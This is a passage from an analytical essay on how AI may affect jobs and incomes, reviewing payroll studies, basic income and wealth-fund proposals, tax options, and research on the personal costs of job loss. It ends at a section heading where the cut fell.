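Interest rates appear to explain almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity to them uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

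Over-hiring by technology firms does not explain the gap either. Excluding computer occupations barely changes it, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. To allow for over-hiring elsewhere, the researchers compared exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, since a firm that had hired too many people would cut both. Exposed jobs for young workers still tended to do worse, but the estimates were less precise and varied with the size of the firms included.

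The test for outsourcing used jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, because these would also be hard to send abroad. Young people's employment in these jobs also grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher.

Education is harder to rule out. Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, which could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach. In that case, holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect, and the true figure is closer to 18 points. The payroll data cannot show which explanation is right.

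The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, exposed jobs for young workers gained about 13 points relative to unexposed ones, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had occurred by late 2022 and could be a return to normal, but that would not explain the other 17.

The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the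 survey weights its answers.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for signs of harm in official unemployment data for June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either.

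The two studies can both be right, since large firms may be hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs while those beginners find work at smaller firms or in other occupations. The payroll study is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs at large firms have fared worse, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures every month, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to other causes.

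### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

Companies only occasionally blame AI for job cuts. From January to September 2025, American employers attributed 17,375 layoffs to AI and 208,227 to economic conditions, according to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in AllMind's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*.

Either number could be misleading, because companies choose the reasons they give for layoffs. A company may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales or overhiring, since investors may prefer that explanation. Critics call this "AI washing". A company may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs within months of October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to the news site Briefly. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a count of layoffs will also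 miss most of its effect.

### Who has lost work or pay

In the payroll data, employment has fallen most among young software developers and customer service workers. Women are more exposed to AI than men, with 43.8% working in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4% of men. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in those occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% for men that age. But young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI cannot account for the whole difference.

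AI also does not obviously explain the fall in employment among older men, because experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have done about as well as those in other jobs. Older men and young women have had some of the largest falls in employment since early 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Young Men Are Not the Ones Struggling in the Post-2024 Job Market* (2026).

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found lower pay but no loss of jobs. Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in those where people used Claude most. They put the loss at $28 billion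 a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. For service workers they estimated a fall of 24.3%, which seems too large to blame on AI alone. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and some of the slowdown may have been a return to normal.

There is little sign so far that many office workers have lost their jobs to AI and been unable to find others. The Yale researchers found that unemployed people from highly exposed jobs were not staying out of work longer than before, according to Briefly. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California, and Gould notes in *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* that long-term unemployment across all occupations was still rising in August 2026. None of these studies followed individual workers after they lost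 a job to AI.

The labour share has probably fallen, though AI may have little to do with it. The share's growth rate is roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in prices and in output per hour. In the year to November 2026, average hourly pay rose by 3.0%, the slowest rate since May 2021, while prices rose by nearly 4%. Even with no growth in output per hour, a labour share of 58% would fall to about 57.4%. The actual fall may be smaller, because employers' health insurance costs also count as labour income and are rising by 6.4% a year. Pay that lags behind prices will lower the labour share whether or not machines are replacing workers, and the share was falling for decades before ChatGPT.

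### How much cognitive work still needs people

Machines have not yet taken over most paid work, even in the occupations where that should happen soonest. Such a takeover is the first step in the argument about servitude. In the ADP sample, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, firms would also be producing much more per hour of human work, but Baker (2026) sees little evidence of this in *Five Takeaways from the August Jobs Report*.

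But these figures are a poor guide to the next few years. The payroll data stop in June 2026, before the release of the models that Epoch tested in November, and firms usually need time to reorganise around a new tool. An AI that does 80% of a task properly may save its user some time, but someone still has to check the work and fix the rest. Once the AI reliably does the whole task, the employer no longer needs that person for it. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach that point in one task after another, as it did with Epoch's charts. Employment could change little while AI improves a great deal, and then fall quickly in occupations where AI reaches that point in most tasks at about the same time.

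## How people could be paid if wages no longer support them

If office jobs disappeared quickly, most of the people who lost them would have little else to live on. In Lichtenberg (2026), *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, Khosla estimates that labour receives $15 trillion of American GDP, a little under half of the total of about $32 trillion. (The 58% quoted earlier uses a different definition of the labour share.) Most of the rest goes to owners, and ownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work.

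In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% held no shares. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house earns nothing extra when robots become more productive. Small savers also cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing AI firms, because those firms are private.

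Trammell and Patel suggest that if automation wiped out wages and nothing else changed, the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Without wages, inheritance would matter much more, because people could no longer work their way up from nothing, and a family that spent its capital could probably never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs. In making this forecast, they assume that some of the rich keep saving most of their income for generations.

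### The cost of a basic income

The simplest remedy is a basic income. Suppose the US government paid every adult $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, slightly above the 2025 poverty guideline for a person living alone. With about 270 million adults, this would cost $4.86 trillion a year, or 15% of today's GDP. Federal taxes raise about 17% of GDP, so Congress would have to almost double them or cut other spending. The net cost would be lower, because the payment could replace some existing benefits and well-paid people would return much of theirs in tax.

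Now suppose that AI doubles GDP and halves the labour share. At constant prices, the sums look like this:

| | Today | After the change, same payment | After the change, payment doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32 trillion | $64 trillion | $64 trillion |
| Labour income | $15 trillion | $15 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Other income | $17 trillion | $49 trillion | $49 trillion |
| Cost of the basic income | $4.86 trillion | $4.86 trillion | $9.72 trillion |
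| Cost as a share of GDP | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Cost as a share of labour income | 32% | 32% | 65% |
| Cost as a share of other income | 29% | 10% | 20% |

Workers as a group earn what they did before, because they get half the share of twice the income. The basic income becomes much easier to afford, but only if the government taxes something other than wages. If the payment rose in line with GDP, so that recipients did not fall behind everyone else, a tax on wages would have to take almost two-thirds of all pay to cover it. Some of the "other income" is not available to tax, because it replaces worn-out machines and buildings or already goes to governments.

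Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking rules that would protect its lead. A tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic money, but a large firm could bear it more easily than a small rival.

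Amodei also wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Under current American law, growth does less to fund shared prosperity than one might expect. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) modelled a scenario in which AI makes GDP 16% larger after thirty years and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal revenue grows only slightly faster than GDP. Federal debt ends up lower by 39% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, including pensions that rise only with prices. Growth would therefore leave little room for a new benefit unless Congress let existing benefits fall behind the economy or raised taxes.

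### Shares in the machines

Instead of taxing owners every year, a government could hold shares through a public wealth fund and pay the returns to citizens. Who pays for the fund depends on how it gets the shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, the threshold reported by Fortune (2026). Existing shareholders would bear the cost. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America just over $1,000 a year. To pay every adult $18,000 at the same rate, the fund would need about $97 trillion, roughly 14 times the estimated $7 trillion. Fast-growing companies also tend to pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay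 even the $1,000.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI did not say in its paper where the money would come from. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Salvaggio regards the paper as partly an advertisement (*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, 2026). Donald Trump has also said he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom, according to *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026). In Britain the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help finance AI infrastructure and share the proceeds (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

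Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Kimball (2026), writing from the opposite political side to Sanders, objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with such a stake would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. It would also lose dividends whenever it imposed a costly safety rule. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions, but its members would know that payments to every family depended on the share price.

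Futurism objects that such a fund ties the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Holding shares in thousands of companies across many industries, as OpenAI's version might, would reduce that risk, but the fund would also gain less if most of the profits went to a few AI firms.

A more personal version is universal basic capital, in which each citizen owns a stake. Under one proposal, large firms would transfer part of their market value to a fund that issued everybody an equal "supershare". Existing shareholders would again bear the cost, unless the government bought the shares with tax money. The scheme would have to prohibit citizens from selling their stakes, because anyone who sold theirs to get through a bad winter would have neither a wage nor any capital the following year, and the buyers would mostly be people who already owned a lot. But if nobody can sell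 a stake or borrow against it, owning one feels much like receiving a basic income that rises and falls with profits.

### Which taxes would last

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax as wages shrink. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, as the version published by the Brookings Institution discloses.) They divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour earns little but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems or a few owners who already have all they want absorb a growing share of output, most of which people never consume.

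For the first stage they recommend taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax at rate *c* has the same effect as taxing both wages and existing wealth at the rate

*c*/(1 + *c*).

With a consumption tax of 25%, for example, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax. This is equivalent to a 20% tax on the money spent (0.25/1.25), whether it came from a salary or from a grandfather's shares. Unlike a yearly tax on investment returns, the consumption tax does not discourage saving, because its rate is the same this year and next.

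Americans spend about two-thirds of GDP on consumption, so a 25% tax on all of it would raise roughly $4.3 trillion, nearly enough for the basic income above. But recipients would pay the tax too. Their $18,000 would buy goods worth only $14,400 before tax, which is below the poverty guideline, so the payment would have to be larger to give the same standard of living.

In the second stage, a consumption tax misses most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on capital owned by AI systems depends only on how impatient people are, and is about 4%. Under other plausible assumptions, it is about 11%.

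They apply the same distinction to the taxes most often proposed for AI. A tax on computing power in the first stage would discourage companies from building data centres that make everyone richer. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, does less damage if consumers pay it and businesses are exempt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for such taxes, but only for the first stage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics also think robot taxes are hard to define and administer.

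It would be better to tax profits above the minimum that investors require, because taxing them does not discourage investment. But these profits are hard to identify. An investor who made a fortune from OpenAI may have been overpaid, or may have been compensated for taking a gamble that usually fails.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compared the main proposals at three stages of automation. In the first, AI is only a tool. In the second, it can do some essential tasks alone, and in the third it can do all of them. Their model separates physical capital, such as computers and robots, from the AI software that runs on it. In the long run they found:

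| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Auctioned permits to build computers and robots, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Consumption tax, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
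| Tax on AI services or tokens, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The ranking is the same at every stage, but it matters more at the third, when nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. Token taxes reduce inequality at first, but their effect fades as AI improves. Software is easy to copy onto any available computer, so computers become the scarce input and their owners collect the income. However, a company with the only good model might keep charging a high price for it, and the framework excludes such monopoly power by design.

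The results measure inequality, not whether the poorest people have enough to live on. A token tax that raised a tiny share of an enormous GDP might still feed everybody. Growiec and colleagues also treat a basic income as having no effect on inequality by itself, because an equal payment doesn't change the gap in dollars between a cleaner and a surgeon, though it would greatly help a cleaner who had just lost their job.

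Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital to one on consumption. They accept that a flat consumption tax is more efficient, but point out that somebody who reinvests everything hardly pays it, so ownership of capital would keep concentrating. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they can spend themselves, so the tax would be less likely to discourage saving. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is mostly about the goal. A consumption tax could pay everyone enough to live on for a long time, but it would do little to spread ownership.

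Land is another candidate for taxation, because nobody can move it abroad to avoid the tax. But natural resources, including land, earn no more than about 5% of total income. If that share applied to the United States, taxing all of those earnings away would raise at most $1.6 trillion, a third of the cost of the basic income.

### Would falling prices do the job?

Musk and Khosla expect AI to make goods so cheap that money matters much less. Khosla predicts that by 2040, $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today, including housing, education, food and health care. People with no income would still need redistribution, because they could not buy food even at those lower prices. Khosla expects governments to pay the smaller sum that people would then need.

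Falling prices also do not make a generous payment as cheap as it sounds. Giving 270 million adults what $100,000 buys now would take $27 trillion worth of goods and services at today's prices, or 84% of current GDP. If output doubled, it would take 42%. It would take 8% only if output rose about tenfold, and then the government could afford it whether or not prices had fallen. The $10,000 figure therefore depends on a huge increase in production.

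Some things, such as land, may not get cheaper. A household with an income of $100,000 might spend $12,000 a year on the land under its home, through the rent or the mortgage. If food, medicine and building work became free but land did not, an income of $10,000 would still be too little to cover it. Richer people might also bid up the price of the best locations. Debts stay the same when prices fall, so a family that owed $300,000 on its house would still owe that much after its wages had disappeared.

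Trammell and Patel worry less about housing. Most of the price of an ordinary American house pays for the building or for being near other people. The median house price would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If robots built houses cheaply and nobody had to commute, people could move to where land costs little. This seems right for people willing to move, but somebody who wants to stay near a sick parent in San Francisco would still need a lot of money. Cheap housing would also help tenants but hurt families who hold most of their wealth in a house.

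Governments could instead provide some services free, funded by taxpayers and distributed according to need, so a diabetic would get more health care than a healthy neighbour. Texas and New Mexico already use their public funds mainly to pay for education. Khosla expects most health care, other than procedures such as heart surgery, to become nearly free to provide, but care that still requires human labour will not be. One commenter objected to Khosla's prediction about money on the grounds that police, doctors and nurses will not work for nothing (Lichtenberg).

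Free services protect people from rising prices better than a fixed payment does, and they reduce the basic income people need. But they also leave people with less choice. A free flat in the wrong town may be worth less to someone than the money spent on it, and a government cannot anticipate everything people need, such as a plane ticket to a funeral.

### Mechanize's case for optimism

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, expects people to prosper on investments and transfers after wages collapse. Its goal gives it a strong reason to predict a good outcome, but its argument does not depend on trusting the company.

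In developed countries, public social spending rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first, although many rich people opposed it. Mechanize concludes from this that the rich have less political power than people think, and that a much richer society would share even more. If GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. For 270 million adults, that comes to about $40 trillion, or 13% of a GDP of $320 trillion. The basic income described above would take a larger share of GDP today.

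The weak point is the assumption that tax revenue grows with GDP. Most federal revenue now comes from wages, which Mechanize expects to collapse, so Congress would first have to shift taxes to capital or consumption. Welfare states also grew while governments needed workers, so past spending cannot show whether governments would have the political will to keep paying once they no longer needed them.

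Mechanize adds that even a small amount of capital will probably be enough for a comfortable life. At a 5% return, $360,000 of shares produces $18,000 a year. If returns rose to 50%, which is possible in an economy of self-replicating robot factories, $36,000 would produce the same income. That would support many people with modest pensions, but not the quarter of Americans with no wealth. Mechanize acknowledges that people with almost no capital might starve, though it considers the risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

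The company offers Qatar as a model for the future. Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce there, and citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. Under this model, machines would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and people would be supported as its citizens are. But Qatar pays its citizens largely out of gas revenue that the state controls. If private companies owned the machines, the state would have to collect the money first.

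Mechanize also compares work to child labour, which families gave up as machines made them richer and which governments then outlawed. It suggests that future law might treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane, a view similar to judging today's jobs as servitude. But children could stop working because their parents earned more, whereas adults would need another source of support.

### Countries that own few AI companies

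Most of these plans share one country's gains among its own residents. People in Kenya would get nothing from Sanders's fund, even if AI made in California had replaced every call centre in Nairobi.

For 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and know-how to make cheap labour more productive. When machines can run without that labour, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Oil or minerals could help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

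In Growiec and colleagues' framework, foreign ownership can even reduce inequality within a country, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but the country as a whole is also poorer.

A country without AI companies can still tax what its residents buy. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption, and Kenya could do so by charging value-added tax on subscriptions to American AI services. One version of universal basic capital would base each firm's contribution on its sales within the country, wherever the firm had its headquarters. Both depend on residents having money to spend, so they would raise the least money where people had lost the most income.

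Taxing capital is harder, because investors can build the next data centre somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If all new investment goes to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Factories that need no skilled workers could also be built almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax on capital would need international agreement, and sharing the proceeds worldwide seems even less likely.

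### If the jobs go first

Even a good plan could come too late for many people. Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that the welfare state, the income tax and other great changes in public finance each followed a major economic shift, "sometimes belatedly".

The pace of job losses greatly affects how many people would need support. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill falls slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other fields, so fewer lose their jobs. Even in their harshest scenario, where all the gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population, the number of workers falls by only 6% over thirty years. If clerical work collapsed suddenly, far more people would claim government support just as tax revenue from wages was falling.

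A fund built from savings would take especially long. If the United States put 1% of today's GDP into one each year and reinvested a 5% return, it would need about 57 years to reach the $97 trillion that the $18,000 payment requires. A 10% return would halve the fund needed and shorten the time to about 29 years. Taking shares outright, as Sanders proposes, would be much faster, but Congress would have to pass the law. A basic income could start within months if the government borrowed the money, so it suits an emergency better.

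Korinek and Lockwood want governments to prepare now by acquiring shares and improving their systems for taxing consumption. The shares would be a kind of insurance, paying little if AI stalled and a lot if it transformed the economy. Khosla would first abolish federal income tax from 2030 for people earning less than $100,000, and make up the revenue by taxing capital gains like ordinary income. The exemption would be a real gain for an office clerk who still had a job, but it would not help one who had lost their job and had no wages to tax.

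## What losing a job does to people, and how much of it is lost income

People who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterwards, and some die sooner. Replacing their wages would prevent whatever part of this harm comes from lost income. If much of the harm comes from losing the work itself, automation could leave people unhappy even in a country that paid them well, and few would remember their old jobs as servitude.

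### How researchers isolate the effect of losing a job

A simple comparison of people with and without jobs exaggerates the damage, because illness and depression also cost people their jobs. Researchers therefore study mass layoffs and closures, in which an employer cuts so many posts at once that one worker's health or conduct explains little. They follow the displaced workers alongside similar people who kept their jobs, and calculate

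*effect* = (change in displaced workers' pay) − (change in similar workers' pay).

Suppose a steelworker earning $50,000 has to take a new job at $40,000, while similar colleagues who stay at the mill get a raise from $50,000 to $54,000. The effect is a loss of $14,000, not $10,000, because the steelworker would probably have had the raise too.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, applied this method to 13 years of pay records from Pennsylvania. Long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their pay had started to fall before they left, so a comparison with their last pay would have understated the loss. Losses varied little by age or sex. Even workers who found jobs at similar firms lost a lot, which led Jacobson and colleagues to suspect that these workers had lost "some unidentified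 attribute of the employment relationship".

Studies of other states found smaller but lasting losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that in Connecticut, earnings fell by more than 30% at first and were still down by as much as 15% six years later. Workers in Washington state who lost their jobs in the 2008–09 recession were earning 16% less than comparable workers five years later. These losses arise partly because some employers pay more than others for the same work, and people who lose a job with a higher-paying employer seldom find another. This accounts for about half of the earnings that laid-off manufacturing workers lose.

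The effect on health can last as long. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the pay records of long-serving Pennsylvanian men with death records up to 2006. In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gap narrowed quickly, but twenty years later their yearly risk of dying was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase continued for life, a man displaced at forty would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

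An employer who lays off only some of the staff may choose those in poor health, so workplace closures are a better test of whether job loss itself harms health. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) covers every workplace that closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Men's risk of dying rose by 44% over the next four years but not in the longer run, and women's overall risk did not rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled for both sexes in the short run.

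### Minds, marriages, children and towns

*Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined the results of more than 300 studies. About 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Some of that gap reflects who becomes unemployed, but studies that followed people over time found that their distress rose when they lost a job and fell when they found one. Manual workers suffered more than office workers. This is mildly reassuring about AI, but no study has yet followed the office workers it displaces.

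Lost income does not seem to be the main reason that losing a job harms marriages. *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* (Charles and Stephens, 2004) found that American couples were more likely to divorce after one of them lost a job, but not after one became disabled, although the two cost about the same in the long run. The increase appeared only after layoffs, not plant closures. Charles and Stephens suggest that a layoff changes what people think of their partner, whereas nobody blames a worker for a closure. If so, a marriage might suffer less when a machine replaces everyone in an occupation than when only a few workers lose their jobs.

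The evidence on how a father's job loss affects his children is mixed. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) found that Canadian boys whose fathers lost their jobs when firms closed earned about 9% less as adults. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Hilger, 2016) studied layoffs among seven million American fathers and found only slight effects on their children's university attendance and early earnings.

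When a large employer closes, it can also harm people who never worked there. Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) studied 112 American manufacturing counties, mostly in the South and Midwest, some of which lost a car assembly plant between 1999 and 2016. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults were about 85% higher than would have been expected without it. The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them were probably too young to have had a career at the plant, but they had lost the prospect of one. Unlike a basic income, a payment limited to displaced workers would have missed them.

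### How much benefits help

Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose more among men who lost more pay. The pattern held when they predicted each man's loss from how well his old firm or industry had paid, which his later health could not affect. Lost income therefore probably accounts for some of the deaths, even if some men earned less because they were sick.

Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2015) tested this more directly in *Health Effects of Unemployment Benefit Program Generosity*. American states set their own maximum unemployment benefits and change them from time to time. Unemployed men were more likely than others to report poor health, but the difference was smaller in states and years with higher benefits. Cylus and colleagues calculated that raising benefits by 63% would eliminate the difference. This is encouraging, but it is a projection about how people rate their own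 health, which is only indirect evidence of how long they live.

International comparisons give weak evidence for the same conclusion. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did less harm to mental health in countries with strong protection for the unemployed, but these countries also tended to be richer and more equal. Sweden had one of the most generous welfare states in the world in the late 1980s, yet displaced men there still died at a higher rate for four years. The effect then faded, whereas in Pennsylvania it did not. But Sweden also had almost full employment at the time, so the men could find new jobs. Many Americans also lose their health insurance when they lose their job, while Swedes do not.

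Unemployment benefits are also a poor stand-in for a basic income. In most American states they normally stop after about six months, and recipients have to keep looking for work. Recipients may worry about the benefits ending even while the benefits cover their bills.

### Jahoda's list and the village behind it

The best-known account of what people lose besides pay comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile factory. The factory closed during the Great Depression, and most families were soon living on unemployment relief. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied the village in the early 1930s with Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and other researchers, and they published the results in 1933.

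The villagers had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library as before, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Observers timed people on the main street and found that men walked more slowly and stopped more often than women, who still had households to run. The researchers classified families by outlook as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic.

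In a theory that Jahoda developed over the following decades, employment has one obvious function, which is to earn a living, and five "latent" ones that nobody takes a job to obtain:

- **Time structure:** a job divides up the day and the week.
- **Social contact:** it brings people together with others outside their family.
- **Shared purpose:** it involves them in something larger than their own aims.
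- **Status:** it gives them a recognised place in society.
- **Activity:** it makes them do something.

Jahoda wrote that people who lose these things "become disheartened, lose their self-respect and their sense of time" (quoted in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*). Two items on the list, time structure and activity, are close to what critics of wage labour object to. A schedule set for an employer's benefit may burden the employee and still give the day a useful structure.

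The evidence from Marienthal cannot show how much these functions matter, because the villagers were also extremely poor. The unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, the resigned 30, the desperate 25 and the apathetic 19. The relief rules also discouraged activity. One man lost his relief payments because he helped to fell trees in return for firewood.

Later research has a similar difficulty. *Which theory is best?* reports that among unemployed men in Brighton, England, those with more access to the five functions had better psychological well-being. But better well-being may also make it easier to get up on time and see friends. The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda gave too little weight to poverty, which prevents people from planning their lives and living as they choose. If Fryer is right, a secure income would restore much of what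 Jahoda thought only a job could provide. Testing that requires giving some people work and others the same money without working.

### The same money, with and without work

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh. The residents had fled massacres in Myanmar, and Bangladesh does not allow them to take formal jobs. From late 2019, the researchers enrolled 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group got 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey. People in the cash group got 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. People in the third group earned about 450 taka a week by working.

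On about three days a week, the workers walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. Hussam and colleagues then estimated, in simplified form,

*well-being* = *a* + *b* × *cash* + *c* × *work* + controls,

where *cash* and *work* are 1 for people in those groups and 0 for everyone else. Well-being combines measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and stability. Both groups received the same money, so *c* − *b* is the value of the work apart from the pay.

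The estimates were 0.21 for work and 0.06 for cash, though the effect of cash could easily be zero. If both estimates are right, money produced 29% of the benefit of a paid job (0.06/0.21) and the work itself produced the rest. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the killings were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not. The workers also did better on arithmetic and memory tests, which they could not have done just to please the researchers.

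When the eight weeks were over, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week. More than half chose to work for nothing even when they could have had 200 taka for answering a survey instead. (The paper's detailed results put the figure at 55%, and its abstract at 66%.)

The trial gave less clear evidence about why work helped. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference, which is weak evidence against time structure as the explanation. Workers had hardly more conversations than people in the cash group, and the workers who had been most idle beforehand did not gain more than the others. The clearest sign was that people with jobs thought they mattered more to their families. Men in particular ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and, if anything, lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher with either work or cash.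 Of the items on Jahoda's list, status fits this pattern best.

*The Household at Work* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2024) describes a second trial, which involved 2,513 married couples and added a group who did the same kind of work unpaid. In six weeks, paid work raised well-being by 0.11 standard deviations for men and 0.08 for women, about half as much as in the first trial. Unpaid work had almost no effect (0.02 and 0.01), so being busy was evidently not enough, at least when somebody else had designed the task. Cash had almost no effect on men and about half the effect of a job on women. The effects of cash and unpaid work add up to roughly half the effect of paid work, though that difference could be due to chance.

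Bhanot, Han and Jang (2018) had 432 poor people in Nairobi either work or wait for vouchers each day for ten days. Those who worked felt better than those who waited. But a person with a basic income would not have to wait for it every day, so the Rohingya trials are the fairer comparison.

Even these trials compare an unusually good job with an unusually bad form of leisure. The task was light and part-time, and nobody risked dismissal. The people without work were in a crowded camp they could not freely leave, with little to do or to spend money on. A bookkeeper who loses a job but keeps an income can take a course, visit a sister or look after a garden. The trials are good evidence that work can be worth more than its pay, but the 29% figure does not estimate how much of a bookkeeper's distress money would relieve.

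### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

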